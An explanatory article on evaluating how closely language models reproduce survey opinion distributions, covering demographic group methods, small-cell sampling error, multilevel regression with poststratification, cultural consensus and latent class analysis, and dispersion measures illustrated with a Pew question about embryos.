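Demographic traits can help estimate a population's answers even when they barely help predict one person's. If 60% of one group and 40% of another say "yes", the difference matters when estimating how each group answers, but guessing one person's answer from their group will still be wrong 40% of the time. Two methods from 2026 use such differences to bring models closer to survey results.

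*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates a country's answers without using any survey responses. For each question, a language model chooses the relevant traits from a short list that includes education and religion, and always includes age and gender. The method uses public population statistics to combine these traits into groups and removes implausible ones. A language model then writes several different viewpoints for each group and estimates an answer distribution for each viewpoint. The method averages these distributions within each group and then across groups.

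This method came closer to the human answers than Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that produces one distribution for each broad community. It reduced the Jensen-Shannon distance from those answers by 8.4% to 26.4% across GlobalOpinionQA and a subset of questions about health and the environment. On GlobalOpinionQA, for example, the distance for the open model Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.355 to 0.268.

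Much of the gain came from representing disagreement inside the groups. When the researchers kept the same groups but generated only one viewpoint for each, Qwen2.5-7B's distance from the country figures rose from 0.211 to 0.314 on the questions and groups for which they had respondent-level data. On the same data, its distance from the figures for individual groups rose from 0.267 to 0.381. The method's good country results therefore didn't come only from errors that cancelled out between groups.

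The estimates for groups are still rough. If they were exact, weighting each group by its share of the population would reproduce the country's distribution, but the researchers got better results by giving every group the same weight. They found that larger groups tended to have larger errors. The population weights are also approximate, because the method assumes that traits are independent. If 20% of a country's adults are over 65 and 30% have a degree, the method estimates that 6% are graduates over 65. If only 15% of people over 65 have degrees, the true figure is 3%.

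Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Align*, instead train a model on survey data. They use four traits with two values each: gender, education, urban or rural residence, and marital status. They calculate from the World Values Survey how answers differ when only one trait changes, for example between married and unmarried rural women without a degree. They train the model to reproduce these differences and to give a high probability to each group's most common answer.

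Across 14 countries, this training raised the average Wasserstein score of Llama 3.1 8B by 4.5 to 4.8 points out of 100, whether the prompt specified one trait or all four. When the two parts of the training were used separately, training on each group's most common answer lowered the score by about 1 point, while training on the changes between groups raised it by 1.4 to 1.8 points. The demographic differences clearly contributed to the gain, but much of the improvement didn't require modelling the effect of each trait, since SimLLM, another method that trains on survey answers, gained 3.1 to 3.2 points.

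Simply naming the traits in a prompt is less reliable, because it can bring a model closer to the population on average and still leave it wrong about which groups hold which views. In the Korean study, Jang and colleagues found that adding sex, age, education and region to a prompt that said only "Korean citizen" reduced GPT-6-sol's average error from 39 to 30 percentage points. But when they used full persona descriptions and compared pairs of demographic groups, the personas matched the direction of the real difference in 49 of 110 cases and reversed it in 51.

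Both methods also score models only against group distributions. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) points out that a model can get a high group score even if it treats all members of a group as copies of one demographic prototype.

### The cost of small cells

Narrower groups also contain fewer respondents. Czolgowski and Iyasele combine two sexes, four age groups and three education levels, which gives 24 cells per country. A survey of 1,000 people then has about 42 people per cell. For a share near 50%, the margin of error for a simple random sample is

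1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ *n*),

which is 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and 15 points for 42. For a difference between two such cells it is 21 points. To get a 3-point margin in every cell, a pollster would need about 24,000 interviews.

Real surveys are usually less precise than this. With the design effect of the Turkish survey, the margin in each cell would be about 22 points. Cells also differ in size, so some have far fewer than 42 people. Pew Research Center usually plans at least 1,000 interviews per country, but may need more for comparisons within a country (*International Surveys*, 2021). Czolgowski and Iyasele left out some American cells because they had too few respondents.

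With many cells, some differences will also look real by chance. Twenty-four cells form 276 pairs. If opinion were identical in every cell, testing each pair at the usual 5% error rate would still produce about 14 "significant" differences.

Small cells also make models look less accurate than they are. Suppose exactly half of a group would answer "yes", and a model gives "yes" a probability of 50%. The model is right, but if the survey includes only a few people from the group, the percentage who answer "yes" will usually differ from 50% by chance, and that difference will look like the model's error.

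| Respondents in the group | Margin of error | Average apparent error of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 1 point |
| 42 | ±15 points | 6 points |
| 10 | ±31 points | 12 points |

This complicates comparisons between broad and narrow groups. In the *ACE-Align* experiment, the untrained model's average score fell from 81.3 with one trait to 80.6 with four, and the trained model's fell from 85.9 to 85.4. Luo and colleagues treat lower scores for narrower groups as a sign that models handle combinations of traits less well. Sampling error could produce at least part of this fall, because four two-valued traits divide each country's respondents into 16 cells. The researchers excluded cells with fewer than 10 people from training, but estimates from cells just above that limit are still very imprecise.

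### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Pollsters often handle small cells with multilevel regression with poststratification, which estimates opinion in each cell partly from people in similar cells. The method requires respondent-level data and population counts for every cell.

The first step is a regression that predicts individual answers from traits. For a yes/no question, it might be

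log-odds of "yes" = baseline + sex effect + age effect + education effect + cell effect,

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". All respondents over 60 help to estimate the effect of being over 60, so the estimate for female graduates over 60 does not rest on 42 people alone. The cell effect allows for a group whose opinions differ from what its separate traits would predict.

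The regression is multilevel because it assumes that effects of the same kind, such as all the cell effects, come from a common bell-shaped distribution, and estimates how wide that distribution is. This pulls the estimate for each cell towards the prediction from its traits, and pulls small cells hardest. In a simplified form that works directly with percentages, the result is

cell estimate = *w* × share observed in the cell + (1 − *w*) × share predicted from its traits,

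with *w* = *V* ÷ (*V* + *S*). Here *V* is the variance of the true cell shares around their predictions, and *S* is the sampling variance of the observed share.

Suppose 70% of the 42 people in a cell say "yes", but the prediction from their traits is 55%. If true cell shares typically differ from their predictions by 5 points, *V* is 0.05² = 0.0025. *S* is about 0.25 ÷ 42 = 0.0060, so *w* is 0.30 and the estimate is 59%. With 1,000 people in the cell, *w* would be 0.91 and the estimate 69%. If the assumptions hold and the prediction is accurate, the margin of error for the 42-person cell falls from 15 points to about 8.

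The last step, poststratification, corrects for a sample whose composition differs from the population's. The researcher multiplies each cell's estimate by the cell's census population, adds the results, and divides by the total population. The same calculation gives an estimate for any region or larger group made up of these cells.

The method assumes that, within each cell, people who took part in the survey hold the same opinions on average as people who didn't. It also assumes that the regression includes the traits that matter and that the cell effects roughly follow a bell curve. If a small group holds unusual views, the method will make those views look more ordinary than they are. In the example, if the true share is 70%, the estimate of 59% hides more than two thirds of the group's difference from the prediction. A researcher can reduce this problem by including a trait that explains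 the group's views, or by interviewing more of its members.

Even when the method works well, it only improves the estimate of how many people in a cell give each answer. If it correctly estimates that 59% say "yes", the other 41% still disagree with them.

### Where the boundaries go

The results also depend on where researchers set the boundaries between groups. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem because they first noticed it when dividing land into districts, but it applies equally to age bands and income brackets.

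Suppose a country has four equally large age groups: 18 to 29, 30 to 44, 45 to 59, and 60 or over. In the youngest and oldest groups, 30% of people say "yes" to a question, and in the two middle groups, 60% do. A researcher who divides the population at 45 finds that 45% of each half say "yes", and concludes that age makes no difference. Another researcher, who compares people aged 30 to 59 with everyone else, finds a gap of 30 points. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 45% matches both of the first researcher's groups, but is 15 points off for both of the second researcher's.

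Something similar could happen with real alignment scores. On average, the ten models in the Ghent study were less aligned with the youngest and oldest generations than with the population as a whole, so comparing people under and over 45 could hide much of the difference between generations. The average also combines models with quite different age patterns.

Broad demographic categories also hide disagreement. *ACE-Align* divides people into married and not married, so a 19-year-old student and an 85-year-old widower fall in the same group. In its survey data, the trait with the largest effect varies by country and topic. In Australia, it was gender for economic values and education for migration. In India, it was urban or rural residence for both. No single set of demographic groups will therefore suit every question, and some people who share an opinion may not share any recorded trait.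 This is one reason to group people by their answers instead.

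## What is lost when each survey question is summarised separately?

Separate percentages for each question do not show which answers came from the same person, so a researcher cannot use them alone to group people by their answers.

Suppose a survey asks two yes/no questions, one about raising taxes and one about admitting more immigrants. In each of two countries, 50% of people say "yes" to each question, but the countries differ in how individuals' answers to the two questions are paired.

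| Taxes, immigration | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 50% | 25% |
| Yes, no | 0% | 25% |
| No, yes | 0% | 25% |
| No, no | 50% | 25% |

The first country has two camps that disagree on both questions. The second has four equally common types of people, and a person's view on taxes doesn't help predict their view on immigration. This difference is visible only in respondent-level data, and a file like GlobalOpinionQA would contain identical entries for the two countries. A model that answered "yes" half the time would match both perfectly.

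The difference grows with the number of questions. If the survey had ten questions of this kind, everyone in the first country would answer "yes" to either all ten or none. In the second, 66% of people would answer "yes" to four, five or six.

The separate percentages do limit how people's answers can combine. If 90% of people say "yes" to each of two questions, between 80% and 90% must say "yes" to both. If 50% say "yes" to each, anywhere from 0% to 50% could say "yes" to both. The range of possible overlap is widest when opinion on each question is evenly split.

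Scoring a model against each individual doesn't solve the problem if the researcher reports only the average score. A model that always answers "yes" agrees with people on half the questions, on average, in both countries. In the first country, it agrees with half the people on every question and with the other half on none. In the second, it agrees with a quarter of the people on every question, with half on one question, and with the remaining quarter on none.

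### Do opinions combine in the same way everywhere?

*The network structure of cultural distances* (De Benedictis, Rondinelli and Vinciotti, 2020) studies how answers combine in 54 countries. It uses World Values Survey data on the ten attitudes behind Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map, such as national pride, trust and the importance of God. For each country, it estimates which pairs of attitudes remain correlated among individuals when the other eight are held constant.

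In all 54 countries, people who accepted homosexuality also tended to accept abortion. Other links between attitudes varied by country. In Sweden, views on homosexuality were linked to six of the other nine attitudes. National pride and the importance of God were both linked to happiness in Tunisia but not in Sweden.

De Benedictis and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of countries in two ways. One compared the share of respondents who gave each answer, and the other compared the links between questions. The first measure had a correlation of 0.865 with distance on the cultural map, while the second had a correlation of only 0.055. Countries close together on the map are therefore hardly more likely than distant ones to have opinions that combine in similar ways. Sampling error probably lowers the second correlation, because a national survey measures the 45 links between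 ten attitudes less precisely than the ten averages.

### Matching the questions but not the correlations

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* tested whether models that match a group's answers to single questions also reproduce the relationships between questions. It covered ten groups (men, women, people over 30, old people, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, Middle Easterners, liberals and conservatives) and 193 questions from the World Values Survey.

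The researchers compared two ways of making a small model, Phi-3 Mini, answer like a member of each group. They used persona prompting, which tells the model whose perspective to take, and OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of the groups. They collected 500 answers for each group and question. For eight of the ten groups, OpinionGPT's distribution of answers was closer to that of human respondents than persona prompting's was.

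To compare the relationships, they calculated each group's average answer to every question with an ordered scale. They then correlated the averages for each pair of questions across the ten groups. For example, if groups that value religion more also value obedience more, those two questions have a positive correlation. They checked how well the models' correlations matched the human ones.

| Source of the correlations | Match with the human pattern | Typical error |
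|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Human averages, shuffled | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| Two random halves of the human data | 0.999 | 0.006 |

Persona prompting does better than OpinionGPT on the match, which is itself a correlation, and this reverses the ranking of the two methods. OpinionGPT still has the smaller typical error, because its correlations were slightly closer to the human ones in size. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 broad topics, persona prompting did better on both measures. On the match, both methods are far below the 0.999 that a perfect model could reach.

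These correlations describe groups, and correlations among individuals can be quite different, as Robinson showed with census figures. If men, women, Germans, liberals and all the other groups were each split evenly between the two camps of the first imaginary country, every group's average would be 50% and the averages would not reveal the camps. The study could not analyse individuals because it collected the answers to each question separately. The model's tenth answer about religion is not linked to its tenth answer about obedience, so there are no simulated people whose answers could be correlated.

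To fix this, the researchers propose having the model answer the whole questionnaire in sequence, taking its earlier answers into account. Each run would then produce one complete simulated respondent.

Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, tested this approach and improved on it. They trained one model to predict answers to single questions and another to fill in whole questionnaires, using real people's complete answers to the European Social Survey. Their own method combines the two. The second model generates many complete questionnaires, and the researchers select some more often than others until the share of each answer matches the first model's predictions. They never change an answer within a questionnaire, so each one keeps its original combination of answers.

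The table shows results for one of their models, Qwen3.5-9B, in countries left out of the training data. Cronbach's alpha, which here measures how well each person's answers to related questions go together, would be 1 in the first imaginary country and 0 in the second.

| Method | Error on single questions | Error on combinations of answers | Error in Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question separately | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.493 |
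| Questions in sequence | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.089 |
| Combined method | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.028 |

The model that answered questions separately was very accurate on each one, but its alpha was off by almost 0.5. Answering in sequence corrected most of that error but reduced accuracy on single questions. Only the combined method did well on both, and it too depends on respondent-level data. In another test, 1,000 complete questionnaires were enough to improve alpha greatly.

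With such data, researchers may not need a language model. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares language models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that generates artificial respondents with the same answer shares and rank correlations as the real ones. If a language model does no better than the copula on these measures, it adds nothing to what the survey data already contain.

### Camps that exist only in the model

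In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) had 28 language models play individual people and compared their answers to 52 questions about attitudes with the 2024 General Social Survey. The personas' opinions were much more closely tied to one another than real people's, and demographic traits accounted for more of the connection.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found the same in three US surveys. They gave three models the age, sex, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents. The models' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as the real answers. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in the real ones. GPT-6.1-Sol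 gave the most extreme results. It was the only model that answered all the questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

A model can exaggerate how closely people's answers to different questions are related without changing the national percentages. Suppose a country has two equally large parties. On each of two unrelated policies, 70% of one party and 30% of the other say "yes", and within each party the two answers are independent. Across the country, 50% say "yes" to each policy, and the answers correlate at only 0.16. A model that gives every persona its party's majority answer also produces 50% on each policy, but its answers correlate at 1, because it leaves out the 30% of each party who disagree with the majority on each policy.

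After Bang and colleagues adjusted the models' answers to match the human percentages on every question, answers on unrelated issues in one survey were still about 1.5 to 2.4 times as correlated as people's real answers.

Some of the gap could come from random errors in people's answers, which weaken the correlations between them. If half the variance in each human answer were error, the correlations would be half their true size. Error of that size could account for a ratio of 1.6, but not 4.6.

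Adding randomness to the models' answers also lowers the correlations, but it does so by making the answers inconsistent, whereas people mostly repeat theirs when interviewed again ten days later. With one of the models, Qwen, the usual ways of making personas more varied reduced this consistency to between 33% and 59% of the human level. Bang and colleagues got better results by giving each persona lasting differences from its party, such as being more conservative than most fellow Democrats on taxes, but the errors were still larger than the differences between two samples of real people.

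*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends that evaluators treat correlations that are tidier than those in human data as a failure. Researchers could easily mistake strong, tidy correlations for a sign of quality.

### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists use cultural consensus theory to find out whether a group shares one set of answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed it in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) for questions about local knowledge, such as the names of plants, where the researcher doesn't know the correct answers. They reasoned that people who know more will agree more with one another.

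In the simplest version, for true/false questions, each person has a competence *D*, the probability of knowing the answer to a question. Otherwise they guess. Two people then give the same answer with probability

match rate = ½ + ½ × *D*₁ × *D*₂.

Suppose Ana and Ben give the same answer to 86% of the questions, Ana and Carla to 77%, and Ben and Carla to 74%. The products of each pair's competences must then be 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. The only competences that fit are 0.9 for Ana, 0.8 for Ben and 0.6 for Carla. The researcher can therefore work out how much each person knows without having the correct answers, and then estimate those answers by giving Ana's responses the most weight.

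The model works only if each question has one correct answer for everybody, people answer independently, and the questions are equally difficult. Romney and colleagues add that, apart from sampling error, everyone's answers must correlate positively with everyone else's. If some correlations are truly negative, the group doesn't share the same knowledge and the model doesn't apply.

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied a version of the method to opinions in the World Values Survey. It has four steps:

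1. Arrange the answers in a table with a row for each person and a column for each question.
2. Calculate the correlation between every two people's rows. The results form the agreement matrix.
3. Find the first factor of this matrix. It assigns each person a number, called a loading, so that multiplying two people's loadings comes as close as possible to their correlation. The share of variation that the factor explains measures the strength of the consensus. The size of a person's loading, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is their competence score.
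4. Average the answers to each question, giving more weight to people with higher competence. This is the consensus answer.

Opinions have no correct answers, so "competence" here means only that a person agrees with the prevailing pattern, as Pothugunta and Lalor point out.

The method uses respondent-level data and can detect disagreement that percentages hide, but it can fail when a group has two opposed camps. Suppose half the people answer four questions "yes, no, yes, no" and the other half answer "no, yes, no, yes". Answers correlate at 1 within each camp and at −1 between camps. A single factor explains all these correlations, with positive loadings for one camp and negative loadings for the other. Pothugunta and Lalor's formula ignores the sign, so everyone gets a competence of 1, the consensus appears perfect, and every consensus answer is halfway between "yes" and "no". Romney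 and colleagues require positive correlations, which would have ruled this case out. Researchers can detect the problem by checking whether loadings have opposite signs.

Correlations also ignore differences in level. If one person answers 1, 2, 3 on a scale from 1 to 4 and another answers 2, 3, 4, their answers correlate perfectly, even though the two people disagree on every question. The method could therefore find strong consensus on corruption among people who agree about which institutions are most corrupt but not about how corrupt they are.

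### When models overstate a consensus

Pothugunta and Lalor compared people in ten countries with ten language models on 146 questions in twelve subject areas. They asked each model in six ways how someone from each country would answer, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. They then calculated how often the models' consensus answer, rounded to the nearest option, matched the human one, and compared the strength of the two consensuses.

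The table shows four of the subject areas. Each cell gives the average for five countries the study calls "multi-culture", followed by the average for five it calls "single-culture". A positive difference in strength means the models agreed with one another more than people did.

| Subject | Same consensus answer | Difference in strength |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80% / 88% | +0.23 / +0.12 |
| Religious values | 100% / 80% | +0.17 / +0.18 |
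| Science and technology | 36% / 48% | +0.20 / +0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% / 36% | −0.03 / −0.31 |

On corruption and religion, the models usually identified the consensus answer but overstated how strong the consensus was, which Pothugunta and Lalor call consensus inflation. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another on answers that mostly differed from the human consensus.

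The design was likely to cause some inflation. The 60 sets of answers come from only ten models, each asked nearly the same thing six times with no randomness in its output. The prompts also asked about "someone" from the country, which invites a guess at the typical answer. Sixty pollsters guessing the typical German answer would agree more than sixty Germans giving their own. The experiment shows that these models give similar answers for a country's typical resident, but it doesn't measure how varied their answers would be if they were prompted to answer as different individuals.

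The division into single-culture and multi-culture countries is also doubtful. It rests on ethnic fractionalisation, the probability that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic groups. If each group's share of the population is *s*, this is

fractionalisation = 1 − (sum of *s*² over all groups).

Japan (0.011), the Netherlands, Armenia, Greece and Germany (0.168) count as single-culture, while the United States (0.491), Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru (0.657) count as multi-culture. The index includes no information about opinions, so the first imaginary country, with its two camps, would score 0 if everyone there belonged to the same ethnic group. The index also relies on population figures from around 2000, well before the interviews.

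After correction for the number of tests, the two sets of countries differed significantly in only one subject area, happiness and well-being. The models understated the consensus in this area much more in the single-culture countries. Several questions in this area are about how often the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine or a cash income. Four of the five single-culture countries are high-income, compared with one of the five multi-culture countries, so the difference could easily be due to wealth.

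### Grouping people by their answers

Looking for sets of people with similar answers is a more direct way to find out whether a country contains several cultures. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024) notes that researchers have extended cultural consensus theory to allow more than one consensus in a population. Latent class analysis, which Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt used on European values, has a similar aim but doesn't require any consensus.

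Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, explain why average ranks are a poor substitute for individual rankings. In Schwartz's theory, some values conflict, so people who rank conformity first should rank pleasure near the bottom, and vice versa. They list the ideal order of ten values for each type of person. If half a country has the ideal order for conformity and half has the one for pleasure, the average ranks of all ten values lie between 5 and 6.25, so the country appears to have almost no priorities even though everyone in it has strong ones.

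Latent class analysis models the population as a small number of classes. Within each class, a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answers to the others, so any correlation in the whole population must come from differences between the classes. The first imaginary country would have two classes, people who answer yes to both questions and people who answer no to both. The second would have only one, because its answers are already unrelated. The method also estimates each person's probability of belonging to each class.

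The six classes that Magun and colleagues found differ mainly in whether people prefer tradition and security to change, and in whether they put other people's welfare before their own success.

| Share of Europeans | Typical priorities |
|---|---|
| 38% | Only mild preferences |
| 23% | Moderate preference for tradition and for others' welfare |
| 15% | Very strong preference for others' welfare, slight preference for tradition |
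| 10% | Strong preference for others' welfare, moderate preference for change |
| 9% | Very strong preference for tradition, strong preference for others' welfare |
| 5% | Moderate preference for change, slight preference for their own success |

The 15% and 10% classes together make up 45% of people in Nordic countries and 41% in Western Europe, but only 16% in Mediterranean countries and 12% in post-communist ones. The 15% class includes 36% of people in France and 4% in Russia, yet its French and Russian members have much the same priorities. Country, age, sex, education and family background together explained only 7% to 16% of the variation in people's probabilities of belonging to each class. Grouping people by these traits would therefore not have revealed the classes.

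Magun and colleagues also applied the fractionalisation formula to the value classes instead of ethnic groups. By this measure, Germany and the Netherlands, which Pothugunta and Lalor call single-culture, belong to one of the more diverse parts of Europe.

### Are the classes real?

Latent class analysis can divide people into classes even when there are no gaps between them. Suppose people's political views lie on a smooth scale from left to right, with most people near the middle, and their answers to every question depend on their position. The answers will correlate, and the method will fit the correlations by cutting the scale into several classes. People just either side of a cut may have almost identical views. Finding classes is therefore not enough to show that a country has separate camps.

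The number of classes also depends on the method. Magun and colleagues chose six because a statistical test showed no improvement with seven. Magun and Rudnev had earlier found four with a different technique. Witte and colleagues sort people into Schwartz's ten ideal types and do not classify anyone whose answers fit none of them well enough. *Whose Values Support European Institutions?* describes people as mixtures of extreme types, which avoids sharp boundaries.

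The largest class (38%) may partly reflect how people filled in the questionnaire. Its members gave similar ratings to all 21 descriptions, and they completed the main interview in 63 minutes on average, compared with 73 for the class with the strongest preferences. Magun and colleagues suggest that many of them made little effort. Their ratings still had some meaning, because they placed some values above their personal average and others below it. But some of them might move to other classes if they answered more carefully or if the survey measured values differently.

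The evidence that the same types occur across Europe is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of types. Magun and Rudnev's earlier four types and the extreme types in *Whose Values Support European Institutions?* also appeared in every country studied. The order of countries from least to most diverse barely changed when Magun and colleagues used three, four or five types instead of six.

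A researcher who wants to compare a language model with such classes should form them from one set of questions and score the model on another. Members of a class necessarily give similar answers to the questions that define it. If their answers to new questions are also more alike than those of randomly chosen people, the class helps describe opinions beyond the original questionnaire.

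## How can group opinion data be reported so that disagreement stays visible?

Grouping people by their answers requires respondent-level data, which most people who read an alignment score will never look at. They rely on what the pollster and the people who scored the model publish. A few extra figures would show them how divided a group is.

For example, in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 185 Politics January Survey* (2026), US adults said how well the statement "Human life begins at conception, so an embryo is a person with rights" described their views. The answers were 28% extremely well, 11% very well, 17% somewhat well, 19% not too well and 24% not at all well, and 1% did not answer. Numbering the answers from 1 to 5 gives a mean of 3.00, or "somewhat well". However, 52% of people chose one of the two extreme answers, which the mean alone does not show.

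### What should a dataset include?

A dataset should give the number of people who answered each question, because it can differ from the size of the survey. Pew interviewed 8,512 people in January 2026 but showed the embryo statement to only 4,250 of them. *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal* (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo, 2026) reports a margin of error of 2.0 percentage points for half the sample and 1.4 for all of it. A simple random sample of 4,250 people would have a margin of 1.5 points. The survey's design effect widens the margin, so users need the pollster to state it.

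Anyone who receives individual records also needs the weights. Pew deliberately included extra Asian Americans and adults under 30 in this survey, and Democrats and people who lean Democratic were 51% of the respondents but 48% after weighting. Some surveys supply several kinds of weights, so researchers should say which they used. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* used weights that make each country's sample representative. It didn't use the ones that also count people in large countries more heavily, because those countries would then have dominated the results.

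If a pollster can't release individual records, the next best option is cross-tabulations, which count how many people gave each combination of answers. In the same Pew survey, 56% of people said the embryo statement described their views at least somewhat well, and 72% said the same of the statement that the decision to have an abortion should belong solely to the pregnant woman. Based on these two figures alone, anywhere from 28% to 56% of people could accept both statements. Hartig and colleagues report that a third do, a sizeable minority that doesn't belong fully to either side. If the answers were unrelated, about 40% would accept both, so people who accept one statement are less likely to accept the other.

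Cross-tabulations become unwieldy as questions are added. Ten five-point questions have almost ten million possible combinations of answers, so in a complete table nearly every occupied cell would contain one person, and it would amount to the original file without the demographic details. A pollster could instead publish a table for each pair of questions, or 45 tables of 25 cells each. Readers could use these to calculate the correlation between any two questions, but not to count the people who gave a particular combination of ten answers.

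### Measures of spread and polarisation

A report should also include a measure of how much people disagree on each question. The table compares four such measures, using the embryo question and three imaginary groups that each have a mean of 3 on a five-point scale.

| Group | Variance | Normalised entropy | Van der Eijk's agreement | Leik's dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the middle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
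| Evenly spread | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Half at each end | 4 | 0.43 | −1 | 1 |
| Embryo question | 2.40 | 0.97 | −0.09 | 0.68 |

Variance and entropy disagree about which group is the most divided. Normalised entropy is

−(sum of *p* × log *p* over all answers) ÷ log *K*,

where *p* is the share of people giving an answer and *K* is the number of possible answers. It measures how evenly people use the answers and ignores their order. If half the people chose 1 and the other half chose 2, the entropy would still be 0.43, although these people nearly agree. Their variance would be only 0.25.

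Variance takes the order of the answer options into account but can be the same for quite different groups. On a five-point scale, it is 2 if answers are spread evenly, and also 2 if half the people choose the middle and a quarter choose each end. Normalized entropy is 1 for the first group and 0.65 for the second, so reporting both measures is more informative than reporting either alone.

Van der Eijk's agreement coefficient is designed to detect polarisation. It runs from 1, when everyone gives the same answer, through 0 for an even spread, to −1 when half the people are at each end. Ecker (2010), in *User-written Stata Program*, sets out the calculation. It divides the distribution into layers, in each of which every answer in use has the same number of people. If a layer uses *S* of the *K* possible answers, then

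agreement in the layer = *U* × (1 − (*S* − 1) ÷ (*K* − 1)).

The part in brackets is smaller when the layer uses more answers. *U* is 1 if the answers in use are next to one another, and lower if there are gaps between them. To find *U*, take every set of three answers of which exactly two are in use. Let *D* be the number of sets in which the unused answer lies between the other two, and *T* the number in which it doesn't. Then

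*U* = ((*K* − 2) × *T* − (*K* − 1) × *D*) ÷ ((*K* − 2) × (*T* + *D*)).

When half the people choose 1 and half choose 5, there is a single layer. The unused answers, 2, 3 and 4, all lie between the two chosen ones, so *D* is 3 and *T* is 0. This gives *U* = −4/3. Multiplying by the part in brackets, which is 3/4, gives an agreement of −1. By definition, agreement is 1 for a layer with one answer and 0 for a layer with all the answers.

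The embryo question has five layers. "Not at all well" is answer 5, and the shares add up to 99% because 1% of people did not answer. The least common answer has a share of 11%, so the bottom layer contains 11 percentage points from each answer, leaving 17, 0, 6, 8 and 13. The next layer contains 6 points from each of the four remaining answers, and so on.

| Answers in the layer | Points out of 99 | Agreement in the layer |
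|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 55 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 24 | −0.04 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 6 | −0.28 |
| 1, 5 | 10 | −1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |

The average, weighted by points, is −0.09. Americans are therefore spread across the whole scale, with slightly more at the ends than in an even spread, but are far from split into two pure camps. The coefficient doesn't show which answer is the most common and needs at least three possible answers, according to the website of agrmt, a free software package that calculates it. It should accompany the full list of shares, not replace it.

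Ruedin (2026), in *Calculate Concentration and Dispersion in Ordered Rating Scales*, the package's manual, describes about ten alternatives. Leik's dispersion is particularly useful for alignment scores. It equals people's average distance from the median answer, divided by the largest value that this average can have. The median is the single answer closest to everybody on average, so Leik's dispersion determines how well any one answer can represent the group. If a person's score is 1 minus the distance between their answer and the model's, as a share of the length of the scale, then

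best average score for a single answer = 1 − ½ × Leik's dispersion.

On the embryo question, this is 0.66, and a model that gives everyone the same answer can't score higher than that against individuals' answers. An even spread of answers has a different dispersion on scales of different lengths, as Ruedin notes, so comparisons between such scales need care.

Researchers should also calculate the spread of the model's answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* compares the variance of models' answers with that of people's answers, and also measures the distance between their distributions. It divides each variance by the square of the scale's length so that it can average across questions with different numbers of answer options.

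### Reference points for a score

Readers can't tell whether an alignment score is high unless they know what a perfect model and an uninformed one would score on the same questions. To estimate the perfect model's score, researchers can split the respondents at random into two halves, which differ only by chance, and score one half against the other as if it were a model. On the embryo question, the survey's margin of error implies a Wasserstein score of about 0.985 for this comparison. A perfect model would score slightly higher, about 0.99, because two half-samples differ from each other about twice as much as the full sample differs from the population.

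For the lower reference points, researchers can score simple strategies that use little or no information about the group.

| Strategy | Wasserstein score | Average score against individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Other half of the respondents | 0.985 | 0.56 |
| Random answers | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Always the midpoint | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Always the most common answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each of these simple strategies does well on some kinds of group or score. Here, random answers come close to the ceiling on the Wasserstein score because Americans' answers are spread almost evenly. The midpoint scores as well against individuals as any single answer can, because it is also the median. The most common answer does badly on both scores. Researchers therefore need to calculate all three baselines for each question and score they use.

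Listing the scores for random answers and the human ceiling next to the model's own is safer than rescaling the model's score so that random answers get 0 and the human ceiling gets 1. On this question only about 0.03 separates the two reference scores, so small errors in either would greatly change the result. A model with a Wasserstein score of 0.81 would get a rescaled score of about −6.

Scores also need intervals. Researchers usually calculate them with a bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the respondents, in which some people appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the score. The Ghent researchers did this 5,000 times and reported the range that contained the middle 95% of results. A bootstrap requires individual records because the same people answered all the questions, and each person's answers are related.

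The interval should also cover randomness in the model's answers. In the Ghent study, this randomness noticeably changed the overall scores, whereas intervals that covered only the survey's sampling error were narrower than ±0.005.

### A complete report on one question

The following report uses Pew's real figures for the embryo question and an imaginary model. Suppose researchers asked the model the question 100 times, and it answered "extremely well" 0 times, "very well" 10 times, "somewhat well" 50 times, "not too well" 30 times and "not at all well" 10 times.

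| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Survey | 4,250 US adults, January 20–26, 2026, weighted; margin of error ±2.0 points |
| People's answers, from "extremely well" to "not at all well" | 28%, 11%, 17%, 19%, 24%; no answer 1% |
| Model's answers, in the same order | 0%, 10%, 50%, 30%, 10% |
| Mean | People 3.00, model 3.40 |
| Variance | People 2.40, model 0.64 |
| Van der Eijk's agreement | People −0.09, model 0.60 |
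| Wasserstein score | 0.81, give or take about 0.03 |
| Reference points for that score | Other half of respondents 0.985, random 0.96, midpoint 0.66, most common answer 0.50 |
| Average score against individuals | 0.63 (best possible for a single answer: 0.66) |
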